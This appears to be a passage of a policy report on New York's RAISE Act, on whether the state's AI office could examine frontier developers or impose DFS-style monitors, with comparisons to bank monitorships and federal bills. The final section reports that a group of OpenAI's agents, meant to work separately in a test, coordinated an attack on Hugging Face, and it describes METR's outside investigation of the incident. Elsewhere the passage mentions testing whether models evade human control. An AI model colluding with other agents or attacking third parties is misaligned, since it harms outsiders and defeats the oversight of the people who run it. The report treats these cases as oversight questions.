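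The RAISE Act's sponsors included a yearly audit in their first version and removed it in June 2025, which weighs against an audit rule by the office. One deletion is weaker evidence than the years of failed smoking bills in *Boreali*, but the legislature also left the audit out when it rewrote the whole Act in 2026. An audit rule would also require the office to decide who may audit, how independent auditors must be and how much developers should pay. These look like the policy choices that *Boreali* reserves for the legislature. A court would have good reason to conclude that the office was restoring a duty that lawmakers had considered and dropped.

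A developer could argue that the word "consider" in section 1429 lets the office think about additional requirements and recommend them in its annual report, but not impose them. This reading seems strained, since the section is titled "Rulemaking authority" and an office doesn't need statutory permission to consider something, but the wording still leaves room for dispute.

An examination rule would also be hard to enforce. If a developer refused to send a report required by a valid rule, the attorney general could probably seek a penalty for failing to transmit a required document. Refusing to admit an examiner, however, does not obviously match any of the Act's grounds for a penalty.

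### Asking more on the disclosure statement

Section 1428 may give the office an easier way to get information. It requires that the disclosure statement "shall contain all the information required by the office", and then lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Courts try not to treat words in a statute as surplus, and the phrase "all the information" would add almost nothing if the office could ask only for the listed items.

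Suppose the form asked each developer to list the outside tests it had promised in its framework and say which ones it had completed. A developer that had skipped a test would have to admit it, leave the answer out or lie. If the office suspected a lie, it could call a hearing about false information and subpoena the test records. The fine would be only $1,000 a day until the developer corrected the statement. But the correction would reveal the skipped test, and the attorney general could then sue over the breach of the framework.

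This is probably the closest the office could come to an examination without a developer's consent. It would let the office check specific claims against a company's own records, but examiners could not walk around asking about whatever they noticed.

A developer would reply that the listed items all identify the company, so the general phrase should cover only similar facts. The Act also has separate rules for safety information, which cover incident reports, internal-use summaries and published documents. If section 1428 were read to include safety tests, the office could avoid those rules by asking its questions on a different form.

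There is also a practical objection. The Act's exemptions from the state's freedom of information law do not cover disclosure statements. A developer could still invoke the general trade secret exemption, but it would have to argue over individual passages. Because a material change requires a new filing, a busy developer could also be refiling every few weeks if the statement tracked every safety test.

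A moderate version might avoid most of these problems. The office could ask for the names of the outside evaluators and the dates of their work, which are short, factual and easy to check. To be safe, it should adopt the questions as a formal rule instead of adding them to the form, since New York law generally requires public notice and comment before an agency creates new obligations.

### A settlement that includes a monitor

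DFS usually gets its monitors by agreement, and a developer could agree to one too. New York's State Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency end a contested proceeding with a consent order unless a statute forbids it, and the RAISE Act does not forbid it. The Banking Law's provisions on examinations, orders and penalties do not mention monitors, but DFS has used them at banks. A developer that signed an order accepting a monitor would have trouble arguing later that the office lacked the power to impose one.

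But a proceeding over a missing form is a weak basis for years of supervision, and a developer has little reason to agree to it. The table compares the sanctions available under the RAISE Act with some that DFS has threatened to impose on financial companies. It assumes a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Company and case | Money | What else was at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, a full year without a disclosure statement | $365,000, or 0.0007% of revenue, plus any unpaid charges | Nothing that filing the form would not fix |
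| Developer, highest penalty for a first violation | $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue | No licence |
| Developer, highest penalty for a later violation | $3 million, or 0.006% of revenue | No licence |
| Block, 2025 | $40 million | Its money transmitter and virtual currency licences |
| Habib Bank, 2017 | $629 million sought and $225 million paid, or 192% and 69% of the previous year's profit | A branch it had already decided to close |
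| Standard Chartered, 2012 | $340 million | A branch that cleared $190 billion a day |

The developer in the table takes in $3 million about every half hour. In less than four minutes, it takes in enough to cover a year of fines for not filing. The smallest company the Act counts as large has revenue just over $500 million, and $3 million is about 0.6 percent of that, which is noticeable but not frightening.

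A monitor could easily cost more than the penalty it replaced. Promontory's review of past payments at Standard Chartered cost $54.5 million. At a tenth of that, a monitor at an AI developer would cost about $5.5 million, well above the highest penalty for any single violation. A developer that cared only about money would therefore pay the penalty rather than accept a monitor.

The attorney general could seek a larger total penalty by counting many violations. A developer that failed to send four quarterly summaries might owe up to $10 million: $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. At the highest rates, 14 violations would match Block's penalty and 114 would match Standard Chartered's in 2012. The Act does not specify whether each day, model or missing document counts as a separate violation, so the attorney general and the developer would probably dispute the number.

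More violations would still not substitute for the power to threaten a licence. The Act bans developers from operating without a disclosure statement, but a developer can comply by filing one and paying its share, without fixing anything in its safety work.

Other pressures could matter more than the penalties. A public company, or one that wants to go public, may not want investors to read about an open safety investigation for years. After a serious incident, a developer could also face private lawsuits, other states' investigations and calls for stricter laws. The RAISE Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so a small case under the Act could be part of a much larger dispute. A developer in that position might accept a monitor to show customers that an outsider was checking its fixes.

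A settlement would also need some way to punish a breach. Section 44 of the Banking Law has a clause on broken agreements, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent, so the office would have to write penalties into the agreement or sue for breach of contract, which is slower than calling a bank's managers to a hearing.

For these reasons, the attorney general might be better placed than the office to obtain a monitor. The attorney general can settle a RAISE Act suit on terms that a judge adopts as a court order, and a company that disobeys it risks contempt. The monitor could send its reports to DIGIT, which would have more specialised staff to read them.

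The attorney general may also have a stronger option under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which allows suits to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. In November 2022, a Manhattan judge in a case under that section granted the attorney general's request for a monitor at the Trump Organization, over the company's objection. If repeated violations of the RAISE Act count as this kind of illegality, a court might impose a monitor on an AI developer too.

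The developer's best reply would be that the legislature capped the penalties and removed the earlier bill's provision for court orders, so the attorney general should not get such orders through another statute. But the Act also says it does not limit "remedies under existing law", and section 63(12) is much older than the Act. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, though the violations would have to be repeated or persistent, so one skipped test would probably not be enough.

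### Developers that need a financial licence

DFS would have much more power over a developer that entered a business DFS already licenses. For example, a developer might let users keep money in an account for its AI agent to spend. If the developer itself received the money and passed it on, it would probably need a money transmitter licence. It could more easily avoid needing one if the agent only told the user's bank to pay, because the bank would be moving the money.

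Under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 3 § 406.7*, the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) can examine a money transmitter at any time. The subjects include management's policies, compliance with the law and any other matters the superintendent chooses. A licensee that disobeys a subpoena without a reasonable excuse can lose its licence, according to the provision on Public.Law. If the company that held the licence also trained the models, DFS could at least argue that its safety practices were among the "other matters".

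A careful developer would put the licence in a subsidiary, as Facebook did. DFS could then examine the payments business freely but would have to justify any questions about the parent. DFS's virtual currency rule, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 200.13* (2015), lets it examine a licensee's affiliate, but only to determine the licensee's own finances, soundness or compliance. If the subsidiary's payments depended on the parent's model, DFS could ask how reliably the model followed payment instructions. It would find it harder to justify asking for the parent's tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons.

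The New York State Senate's *Unlicensed activities prohibited* (2025) also lets DFS penalise a developer that should have a licence but does not get one. The penalties are on the same scale as those for a licensed company, or up to double that if consumers are harmed, and DFS can order restitution. These penalties are modest for a large developer, but they would give DFS a reason to investigate and would pressure the developer to apply for a licence.

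### AI agents in consumer finance

DFS may be able to ask about some AI products even if the developer has no DFS licence. The Financial Services Law's definition of a financial product or service covers many that companies offer to consumers, but it excludes several categories, such as securities and any product that another state agency regulates to protect consumers. An AI agent that manages a user's bills could plausibly qualify, while one that picks stocks might not.

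If the product qualified, DFS could investigate how it affected consumers under section 301 and use the subpoena power in section 306. Section 301 does not require the company to be a licensee or DFS to suspect misconduct. The superintendent could also write rules for such products under section 302, as DFS did for virtual currency, although those rules would have to pass the *Boreali* test.

The Department is already gathering information about AI agents that deal with consumers, whether the agents come from financial companies, AI developers or other technology firms. Asrow issued a request for information around the start of December 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026), the Department has found that consumers use these agents to compare products, make purchases, cancel subscriptions and manage their finances. Financial companies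 use them for personalised advice and customer service, among other things. The request covers uses and risks, data and training, the actions agents take and the controls on them, and cybersecurity. Asrow said the answers will inform future policy.

This is a request for views, not a demand for records, and it concerns consumer finance rather than catastrophic risk. The two subjects can overlap, though, because a developer may use some of the same tests to check whether its agent will exceed a spending limit and whether the model evades human control. A DFS investigation into lost money could therefore turn up evidence that matters under the RAISE Act. Such investigations would be an unreliable way to supervise safety, because DFS would see only the tests connected to a financial product, and the most dangerous model might be one the developer had never released.

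DFS could also penalise some false statements by a developer that sells a financial product. The New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* covers intentional misrepresentation of a material fact about such a product or "involving any person" who provides one. Read literally, this might include a lie about safety tests that had nothing to do with money, though a court could well find that reading too broad. The maximum penalty is only $5,000 per offence, and the attorney general can seek far more for the same lie under the RAISE Act.

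### Developers as suppliers to banks

Most frontier developers will deal with DFS-regulated companies as suppliers. The Department's cybersecurity regulation requires those companies to manage the risks from outside vendors, including by checking their security. Greenberg Traurig's *NY DFS Proposes Registration Requirements for Credit Reporting Agencies* (2017) describes the regulation as covering companies that operate under a DFS "license, registration, or similar authorization". Filing a RAISE Act disclosure statement does not bring an AI developer under the regulation, because the regulation's own definition counts only authorisations under the banking, insurance and financial services laws.

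The vendor rule binds the bank and affects the developer only through their contract. DFS can examine the bank, read what it has collected about its AI supplier and criticise it for asking too little. The bank can then demand audit rights, prompt notice of security incidents or better evidence of testing. If it gets audit rights, an outside reviewer could work inside the developer without any order from DFS.

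A single bank may have little bargaining power against a developer that supplies half its competitors. But DFS supervises more than 3,000 companies and could tell all of them what to expect from AI suppliers. Developers that want financial customers might then find it easier to offer a standard package of evidence than to argue with each bank. This may be the most practical indirect approach, because DFS would be using its existing powers over companies that already obey it.

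The package would mostly cover what banks need, such as the security of customer data and the reliability of the service. It might include protection against the theft of model weights, since a thief who can steal the weights can probably steal customer data too. It probably would not include internal research models that no bank uses. DFS could not easily fill that gap by inspecting the developer itself, because it needs a judge's approval to examine a firm that only does business with a bank.

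## New legislation and the federal limits on it

The legislature could settle most of the doubts about DIGIT's powers by amending the RAISE Act. New York's banking and financial services laws already contain nearly every clause the office would need. The main exception is a clause on monitors; DFS has usually obtained monitors by agreement.

### What an amendment would need

| Clause | Closest New York model | What would have to change |
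| --- | --- | --- |
| Examination without suspicion | Banking Law, section 36 | Cover safety tests, internal use of models and security |
| Subpoenas | Financial Services Law, section 306 | Apply to any inquiry under the RAISE Act |
| Confidentiality | Banking Law, section 36, subdivision 10 | Cover test details and security measures; allow sharing with the attorney general |
| Ground for a monitor | None; section 39 of the Banking Law comes closest | Name the violations that justify a monitor |
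| Payment | The Financial Services Law's charge for "special services" | Bill the monitored developer alone |
| Hearing | Financial Services Law, section 305 | Require one before the monitor starts |
| Court review | Article 78 | Let a judge pause the order during the case |
| Penalty for refusal | Banking Law, sections 36 and 44 | Set an amount that a large developer would notice |

The examination clause would be easy to copy, but section 36 lets examiners ask a bank about anything the superintendent chooses, and developers would surely oppose that. A narrower clause could let DIGIT check whether a developer follows its framework and whether its reports are accurate. Examiners still wouldn't need to suspect a violation before starting, which would be the biggest change from present law.

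Examiners could only check specific promises. Developers can rewrite their frameworks, so if examinations made precise promises risky, a careful company lawyer would replace a list of named tests with a promise to test "appropriately". The first version of the RAISE Act guarded against this by requiring protocols that a third party could readily check. An examination clause without a similar rule might make the frameworks worse.

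Section 39 lets the superintendent order a bank to stop "unsafe and unsound" practices, but that phrase has no settled meaning for an AI developer. A clause on monitors would be better if it listed the grounds for appointing one, such as a material failure to follow the framework or a false statement about catastrophic risk. The clause should also limit the monitor's term, since the term of Standard Chartered's monitor grew from two years to six. For disagreements, it could use the procedure in Deutsche Bank's 2017 order, which gave the bank 45 days to object to a recommendation.

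Article 78 would give the developer fairly limited court review. The judge mainly asks whether the agency followed the law and had a reasonable basis for its decision, so a developer that disagreed with DIGIT about whether its tests were adequate would rarely get a fresh decision on that question. That may be acceptable for a fine, but the legislature might want a judge to review more closely an order that puts an outsider in a company for years.

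At the Banking Law's highest daily rate, $250,000, a developer that refused to admit examiners for a year would owe about $91 million. That is roughly 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, so a developer with something serious to hide might choose to pay. DIGIT would have far more leverage if it could suspend the disclosure statement that a large developer needs to operate in New York. But that power would turn a registration into something close to a licence, and would probably be the most contested part of the bill.

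### Who wants a stronger Act

Governor Hochul has talked about going further with a "kill switch", but not about examiners. Her idea resembles recent proposals from California's governor and from two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. According to Spangler, the Lieu–Moran bill would make developers keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that in November Hochul called New York's approach "a national model for smart, sensible AI regulation". The state's new AI research centre, based at Binghamton University, will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, which gives the office some of the technical help it would need to run examinations.

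The Act's sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, joined Hochul when she announced DIGIT's first hire in September. Their original bill included a yearly audit, so they presumably still see some value in outside checks. The proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would use state-licensed auditors, who would be easier to discipline than Promontory was. They would have a strong reason not to soften reports for clients, because the state could revoke their licences.

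Ideas for amendments may also come from DIGIT's annual reports and from the attorney general's new AI unit. The unit will help develop policy as well as enforce the law, according to *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

Much of the technology industry would rather have a single federal law, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has been arguing for one in Washington. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that tech companies have already lost fights over overriding state laws in the Senate and in Connecticut. In New York, Tech:NYC welcomed the state law's match with California's. An amendment adding examiners and monitors would end that match, so the group would have an obvious reason to oppose it.

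### Illinois and auditors hired by the developer

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026, which includes a version of the audit requirement that New York dropped. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires.

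Otherwise the Illinois law is quite similar to New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's law and in the amended RAISE Act, but adds stronger rules on internal whistleblower reports and stops local governments from regulating AI. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the audit duty covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

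The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, which is much of what a DFS monitor does at a bank. But a developer can be audited without having done anything wrong, and it hires the auditor itself, which creates the same incentive problem Deloitte had at Standard Chartered. A thorough audit may also cost more than the maximum penalty for a first violation, so a developer that expected only a fine would have little financial reason to pay for the audit.

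*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the technology lobby campaigned fiercely against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. It adds that New York first passed a similar audit requirement, then quietly removed it under heavy industry influence. This gets the order slightly wrong, since the sponsors removed the requirement before either house voted.

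New York may get some benefit from the Illinois audits without changing its own law. Because the state laws are so similar, a developer will probably write one framework for all of them. If an Illinois auditor finds that the developer skipped a test it promised in that framework, the developer has probably also violated New York's law. Section 1429 lets DIGIT add reporting requirements, and it could use that power to ask for a copy of each audit. The developer would already have paid for the audit, so the main objection would be about trade secrets.

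The federal government has also obtained a voluntary promise of audits. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, the day before the RAISE Act takes effect. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By the end of January, the companies should also have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. The White House had already completed a voluntary framework for testing models in August, but Wang (2026) notes in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not publish the document or the testing metrics.

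### Government evaluators inside developers

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, is much closer to bank examination. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, released the draft text on 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

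These evaluators would resemble the examiners whom federal regulators station permanently at the largest banks. Unlike a DFS monitor, they would be there before anything went wrong, and they could test a model the developer never planned to sell. This would fill a large gap in the RAISE Act, under which DIGIT learns about internal models only from the developer's summaries.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate SAFE AI above two other current bills. The bill would allow the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and maintain meaningful human oversight. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Their main complaint is that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power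 to stop a model would apply almost at once. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the second half of 2028.

The two other bills rely on private "independent verification organisations" to do the testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, creating the sort of licence that gives DFS its power over banks. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is looser and would set no binding federal safety standards.

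An earlier version of FRONTIER had more Republican support. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Capitol Releases carries endorsements from Fathom, which favours a competitive market of independent verifiers, and from the Alliance for a Better Future. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

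In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would have needed no licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Alex Bores also criticised the draft.

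A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much tougher rules in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based at developers and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would help established companies more than the public. The objection has some force, because a large company can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small one. But applying the rules only to the few largest developers would avoid most of that problem.

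Reports in July 2026 also described a possible self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines and disciplines them, and is funded by them. Its examiners can insist on answers because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises its work. An AI body without compulsory membership would struggle to oversee the developers it most needed to examine, because they could leave.

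| Proposal | Who would check developers | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor retained by the developer | Bars local AI rules in Illinois | Law; audits from 2028 |
| White House commitments | Auditor hired by the developer | None | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | Overrides some; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part | Leaked in October |
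| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent auditors | Uniform national standards | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Verification organisations | Keeps stronger state laws | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Verification organisations, with government approval of releases | Keeps stronger state laws | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Keeps stronger state laws | Discussion draft |

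### Whether Congress would override New York

A federal statute can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. Congress came closest to preempting state laws on frontier AI with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan joined because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

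The draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it offered federal rules that went beyond New York's in some respects. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists third-party audits, whistleblower protections, and court orders against violations, all of which New York's final law lacks.

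State attorneys general could still have sued, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that the federal government could have frozen a state's case at any time by filing its own. That would have made it hard for New York to negotiate a settlement that included a monitor, because the developer could have held out in the hope that federal lawyers would take over the case and ask for less.

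The draft divided both sides. Several Democrats backed it, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) records that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements for companies. Earlier in the year, the administration had asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*.

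Opinion in Congress then moved in the states' favor. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. New York could presumably still send its own examiners under such a law.

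Even a federal floor could keep some information from New York, though. If federal evaluators produced classified findings about a model's ability to help build weapons, a developer could not lawfully show them to DIGIT. New York might do better to seek an agreement under which the federal evaluators share whatever they can release. Its own examiners could then focus on whether the developer keeps its promises and leave the hardest technical tests to CAISI.

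The bills may also change before Congress votes on them. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then take control of Congress, which will probably make it less likely to broadly override state laws, but the president could still veto a bill that leaves those laws in place.

### The executive order and interstate commerce

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and creates an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. The order does not itself preempt the RAISE Act, because preemption requires a federal statute, a treaty, or a regulation that an agency adopts with authority from Congress. The task force must therefore persuade a judge that a state law violates existing federal law or the Constitution.

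The administration complains mainly that laws differ between states. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. In court, this complaint would probably become an argument under the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states, and courts have inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

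An examination rule would probably survive this challenge because it would treat a developer in Manhattan the same as one in San Francisco. When a law doesn't discriminate against out-of-state businesses, the challenger usually has to show that its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court held that a state law is not invalid just because it changes how companies elsewhere do business. New York could similarly argue that it regulates models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, and that a catastrophe caused by one of these models could harm New Yorkers wherever the model was trained.

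The burden would become harder to defend if many states copied New York. A company can meet different reporting deadlines fairly easily. New York allows 72 hours to report a safety incident and California allows 15 days, so a company that always reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Hosting several teams of examiners who request the same records in different formats would be harder. State regulators of money transmitters already address this problem with joint examinations, and an amendment could require DIGIT to do the same.

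DIGIT would also have trouble inspecting the headquarters of most large developers, which are in California, where a New York official cannot force a company to let inspectors in. Unless the amendment included a consequence in New York, such as suspending the disclosure statement, a developer might ignore a demand to visit its main office.

No lawsuit against the RAISE Act by the task force or a developer appears to have made the news by early December 2026. A challenge may be more likely after 1 January, when the duties begin. The amended Act requires so little of developers that the damage to a company's reputation from suing might outweigh any savings. Companies would have a better reason to sue if an amendment added examiners.

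### The right to object before an inspection

The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects companies as well as individuals. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city law that required them to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, with up to six months in jail for refusing. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four because owners could be punished for refusing without first having a chance to take their objection to a neutral decision-maker.

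The Court did not require a warrant or any suspicion of a crime. The city could serve an administrative subpoena, which an officer can issue without probable cause, and let the owner ask an administrative law judge to cancel it. If the police feared that an owner would alter the register, they could guard it until the hearing.

States have more freedom with "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect inspections without this step. But the Court recognised only four, which were liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. The junkyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), upheld a New York statute. Hotels needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, but they did not qualify, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

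New York would argue that frontier AI poses such a risk, and the Act's definition of catastrophic risk would support that argument. Developers could reply that the state has barely begun to regulate them, whereas governments have inspected mines and liquor sellers for generations. It is hard to predict which argument would win, but the *Patel* majority plainly wanted to keep the exception narrow, and a registration form seems weaker evidence of close regulation than a hotel licence.

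The rule can also apply to routine reporting. New York City passed a law requiring Airbnb and similar websites to hand over detailed data about their hosts every month. In 2019, a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked the law, largely because it demanded so many records without giving the companies a chance to object first. The RAISE Act's quarterly summaries are much narrower, but an amendment requiring developers to send DIGIT all their test records every month could face the same challenge.

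The legislature could avoid most of this risk without giving up much. New York's court rules already let the recipient of a state agency's subpoena ask the agency to withdraw or narrow it, and then ask a judge to cancel it. An amendment could give developers a few days to use this procedure before any penalty for refusing an examination began to run. It could also require them to preserve their records from the moment the examiner asks for them, which would serve the same purpose as guarding the hotel register. A judge would be a safer choice than a DFS hearing officer, whose neutrality the developer could dispute.

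New York could also copy the stricter rule that section 36 applies to banks' suppliers, and require a judge's approval before each examination. This would raise few constitutional problems. But DIGIT would need to justify each examination in advance, and might never look where it had no reason to suspect a problem.

A monitor imposed by the state would probably count as the state's agent, so the same rule would apply to the monitor's access. If the developer had a hearing and could go to court before the monitor arrived, it would already have had a chance to object to the monitor's scope. The order should still let it contest unusual demands later, such as a request to copy a model's weights. A developer that agreed to a monitor in a settlement would normally have consented to the access described there, which is another reason for DIGIT to prefer agreements even if it gained the power to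 impose monitors.

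## What the bank cases imply for a monitor at an AI developer

The table compares the main monitorships. BTMU and Habib had independent consultants instead of monitors, but the consultants did similar work.

| Company | Who chose the monitor | Standard tested | Term | Business restrictions | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Chartered | DFS | Anti-money-laundering rules and the bank's own rulebook | Two years, extended to about six | No new dollar accounts without approval; no dollar clearing for some risky clients | Monitor found faulty software but missed Iranian payments |
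| Deutsche Bank (2017 order) | DFS | Anti-money-laundering rules and corporate governance | Up to two years; still there in July 2020 | None | Some repairs; the Federal Reserve found them too slow |
| BTMU | DFS approved the firm | Sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules, in New York and abroad | From 2013 until the bank left in 2017 | None | Bank changed regulators and dismissed the consultant |
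| Habib Bank | Unclear | Anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules, applied to past payments | Until the review is complete | Branch had to wind down | Branch closed |
| Ocwen | Company, with DFS approval; later DFS | Mortgage servicing and foreclosure law | Two years; then two more, with a possible third | No new servicing rights until it met benchmarks | 1,358 violations found; chairman resigned |
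| Coinbase | DFS | DFS rules on money laundering and virtual currency | April 2022 to at least January 2024 | None | Progress by August 2022; final report not public |
| Block | DFS | Money-laundering rules, tested on sample transactions | One year from April 2025 | None | Not public |

Only Standard Chartered and Ocwen had to restrict part of their business until a monitor was satisfied. In both cases, the restriction addressed a specific fault that a monitor had already found.

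### Whether monitors reduce violations

The table doesn't show what these companies would have done without a monitor. The closest research concerns federal monitors, whom companies accept under deferred prosecution agreements and similar deals. *Out of Site Out of Mind*, by Lindsey Gallo, Kendall Lynch and Rimmy Tomy, found that companies had fewer violations while a monitor was on site, but returned to their earlier level after the monitor left. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* calls the reduction in violations meaningful. Companies' ethics and compliance norms, which the researchers measured using machine learning, also changed only temporarily.

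It is hard to be sure that the monitors caused the reduction, since the threat of prosecution gives a company a reason to be careful during those years anyway. The data can also make a monitor look less effective than it was, because they include only detected violations, and a good monitor will uncover some that would have stayed hidden, as at Ocwen.

If companies do relapse, it matters more for an AI developer than for a bank, because DFS would probably notice a bank's relapse at its next examination, while DIGIT might not notice a developer's at all.

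Research on the underlying agreements is no more settled. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, counts 38 corporations that faced new federal criminal cases after a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement. The count covers agreements in general and does not isolate the effect of a monitor. *Crime and Punishment* found less criminal conduct and accounting misconduct after deferred prosecution agreements, but companies with these agreements were more likely to have later regulatory violations than companies that pleaded guilty.

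Monitors also have drawbacks besides their fees. *Out of Site Out of Mind* found a lasting drop in innovation at the monitored companies. This could be a serious loss at an AI developer, although a risk assessment is supposed to slow some projects down. None of the DFS monitors in the table seems to have a published bill. The nearest figure is Promontory's $54.5 million fee at Standard Chartered, which was for a much bigger job than most monitorships.

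### What the secrecy hides

In *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, published under the name Root, Duke University law professor Veronica Root Martinez set out the usual arguments for and against publishing monitors' reports. Supporters think publication would put extra pressure on the company to improve, while opponents worry that employees would speak less frankly. Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors* quotes a critic who calls the process "entirely a black box".

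Secrecy makes it hard to learn from past monitorships. Outsiders usually can't find out how many recommendations a monitor made, how many the company carried out, or whether the monitor was satisfied at the end. They also can't compare monitors. Navigant and Kroll each spent years at a large bank, but a state agency choosing between them would have to go mostly by reputation.

According to Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023), Martinez has proposed public reporting of how monitorships turn out. In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (2026), she also calls for clearer standards, monitors chosen for their expertise, and meaningful measures of whether behaviour has changed. Without these, she warns, monitorships could become "costly symbols of accountability".

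A bank might want a monitor's full report kept secret to avoid a run, while an AI developer might want secrecy because the report could help a competitor copy its methods or a thief steal a model. A public summary could leave out the details that create these risks and still include the number of required assessments the developer had completed.

### What AI developers have let outsiders see

Several AI developers have invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, to review them without an order requiring it. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, which the public cannot use. This access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work.

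In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately in a test, coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work.

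OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, but none was about whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs were adequate. The visitors could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They also could not use the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut off from its own researchers too.

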